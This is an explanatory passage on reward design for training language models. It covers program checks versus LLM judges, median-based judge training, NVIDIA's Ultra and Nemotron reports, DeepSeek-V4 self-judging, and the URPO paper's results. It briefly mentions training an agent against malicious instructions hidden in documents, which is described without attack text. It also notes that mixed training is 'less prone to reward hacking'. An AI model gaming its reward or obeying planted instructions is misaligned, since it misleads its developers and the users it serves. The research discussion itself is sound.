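Developers usually use programs to grade the tasks that programs can check, and judges for the rest. Good task design can increase the number of tasks a program can check. To train Ultra to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, NVIDIA put such instructions in texts like medical chart notes and support tickets. Each instruction told the agent to use a particular tool in a particular way. A program then checked whether the agent had done so, so no judge had to decide whether the agent's behaviour was safe in general.

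A single answer can also need both kinds of check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a judge to grade answers against a mixed list of criteria. For a verifiable criterion, the judge must extract the relevant value, such as a date or a quantity, from the answer, and a program checks that it extracted the right one. If a criterion is a matter of degree, the judge must predict how much credit the answer deserves.

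Several leading models score each answer separately, and the researchers take the median for each criterion as the correct credit. If three models give credits of 1, 1 and 0, the judge learns to give 1. The median removes one model's error, but not an error that most of the models share.

Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to divide this way, because a program can't check the argument. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA trained Ultra to write proofs for olympiad problems. A DeepSeek model judged four attempts at each problem, and NVIDIA kept the 9,597 problems where the judge accepted one to three of them. NVIDIA used GPT-5.5 to evaluate the trained policy, so the evaluation did not depend on the DeepSeek model's judgments.

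*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all kinds of task at once was more stable and "less prone to reward hacking" than the company's earlier approach of training in separate stages. A plausible reason is that if a habit raises the chat judge's scores but makes the policy worse at mathematics, the policy loses reward on the mathematics problems in the same batch. This would not discourage habits that affect only chat answers.

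A judge can also keep a model from overfitting to automatic checks. NVIDIA included prompts scored for human preferences for this reason when it trained a version of Ultra to follow instructions and avoid false claims.

### Whether the judge caused the improvement

Technical reports are good evidence that a company uses a method and of how it uses it. Their accounts of failure are especially credible, since a company has little to gain by inventing them. The reports are much weaker evidence that a judge improved the model, because developers of large models rarely change one thing at a time. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA changed the judge's reasoning length, the opponent, how scores were combined and the mix of training prompts.

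The final model may also learn from the judge only indirectly. NVIDIA trained separate specialist versions of Ultra, called teachers, and then trained a single model to favour outputs to which the teachers assigned high probability. During this stage, the model's score on Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 60.3 to 63.8. But the teacher for instruction following had learned from programmatic checks and rewards for admitting uncertainty as well as judges' verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judges. The same is true of DeepSeek-V4, because DeepSeek replaced its final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this kind of distillation.

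Developers' reports seldom include comparisons that isolate the judge's effect, but smaller experiments can. Raychev and colleagues trained the same 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge, once after training the judge and once with the judge off the shelf. The policy's peak Elo rating was 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. The ratings depend on the experiment's reference judge, but the comparison at least shows that training this judge changed the outcome.

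### Policies that judge themselves

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself assesses outputs against criteria, replacing the scalar reward model that DeepSeek used to train. Reinforcement learning trains the same network both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with "highly robust scoring" and says that it needs only a small, varied set of human labels, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. The paper does not support these claims with a comparison against a separate judge.

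Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, made that comparison with much smaller models. Their method, whose name stands for Unified Reward and Policy Optimization, puts three kinds of data into one GRPO run:

- **Problems with known answers.** The model solves mathematics and coding problems, and a program supplies the reward.
- **Ranked answers.** The model reads several existing answers to a question and gives each a score. Its reward depends on how well the scores match a known ranking.
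- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight answers, then reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. Those scores become the rewards for the answers.

For the ranked answers, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is higher for answers that rank higher in the data. A perfect ranking receives 1 and a completely reversed one receives −1. If the model ranks four answers and gets five of the six pairs right, it receives $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

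For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the first two kinds of data, so it has some practice at judging before its own scores are used as rewards.

The researchers compared URPO with ordinary GRPO training in which a separately trained generative judge scored the open-ended answers. AlpacaEval measures instruction following and is graded by GPT-4o. The mathematics average covers school and competition problems.

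| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

URPO did better on AlpacaEval from all four starting models, but it clearly improved mathematics only for the original Qwen2.5 model. Training an ordinary Llama 3.1 model directly was unstable and the model's performance collapsed, so the researchers switched to a version that had already received extra training on reasoning.

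Even the Qwen2.5 result is less decisive than it looks. URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval when trained on equal shares of the three kinds of data. With three other mixtures of the same three, it scored between 42.1 and 42.9, about the same as the separate judge's 42.2. Lu and colleagues also emphasise a 36% relative improvement on the AIME mathematics competition, from 12.08% to 16.46%. The test has 60 problems and the model tried each one eight times, so correct attempts rose from 58 to 79 out of 480.

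According to the paper's summary, URPO also produces a better judge, scoring 85.15 on RewardBench against 83.55 for the separate one. But the 85.15 came from a different model, which was trained without open-ended instructions and so never learned from its own scores. That model scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval. The result suggests that practising mathematics and code helps a model judge answers, but it doesn't show that learning from its own scores does.

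The comparison also doesn't show why URPO helped. Its policy learned to rank answers as well as write them, while the policy trained with the separate judge did not. Researchers could separate the effect of ranking practice from the effect of a policy scoring its own answers by giving both policies the same ranking practice and having a frozen judge score the answers of only one.

The practical advantages are clearer. A developer needs to train and store only one model, and the judge can improve along with the policy instead of falling behind it.

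### The risk of shared errors

A policy that judges its own answers may be unable to detect its mistakes. Suppose six of its eight answers to a history question repeat a false claim, and it makes the same error as judge, giving those six answers 8 points each and the two correct answers 5 each. With the usual GRPO normalisation, each false answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each correct one gets −1.73. Training then discourages each correct answer more strongly than it reinforces each false one, because correct answers are rarer. A separate judge could make the same mistake, but is less likely to if it was trained on different data.

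When the model scores its own answers, the danger is errors that favour some answers over others. General leniency is less of a problem, because adding the same number of points to all eight answers leaves the advantages unchanged. URPO also doesn't reward the model for giving its own answers high scores, because it trains the judging only on the ranked data.

A separate judge can share these errors if it is closely related to the policy. NVIDIA built Ultra's judge from an early version of Ultra, and Super's judge from another company's model. Ultra's judge is the larger of the two and may be harder to exploit in general, but it may still miss mistakes typical of its model family.

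Developers do not always reward self-assessment, even when the method they build on does. The reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* has one part for the policy's proof and another for its analysis of that proof. NVIDIA kept most of this design for its olympiad model but set the weight of the self-analysis part to zero.

Labels from outside the model help keep its judgments accurate. When Lu and colleagues removed the ranked answers and kept the other two kinds of data, the model scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, up from 57.2 before training. They conclude that a base model can't become a reliable judge from its own scores alone. They do not report this model's AlpacaEval score, which would have shown how much poor self-judgment harms the policy's answers.
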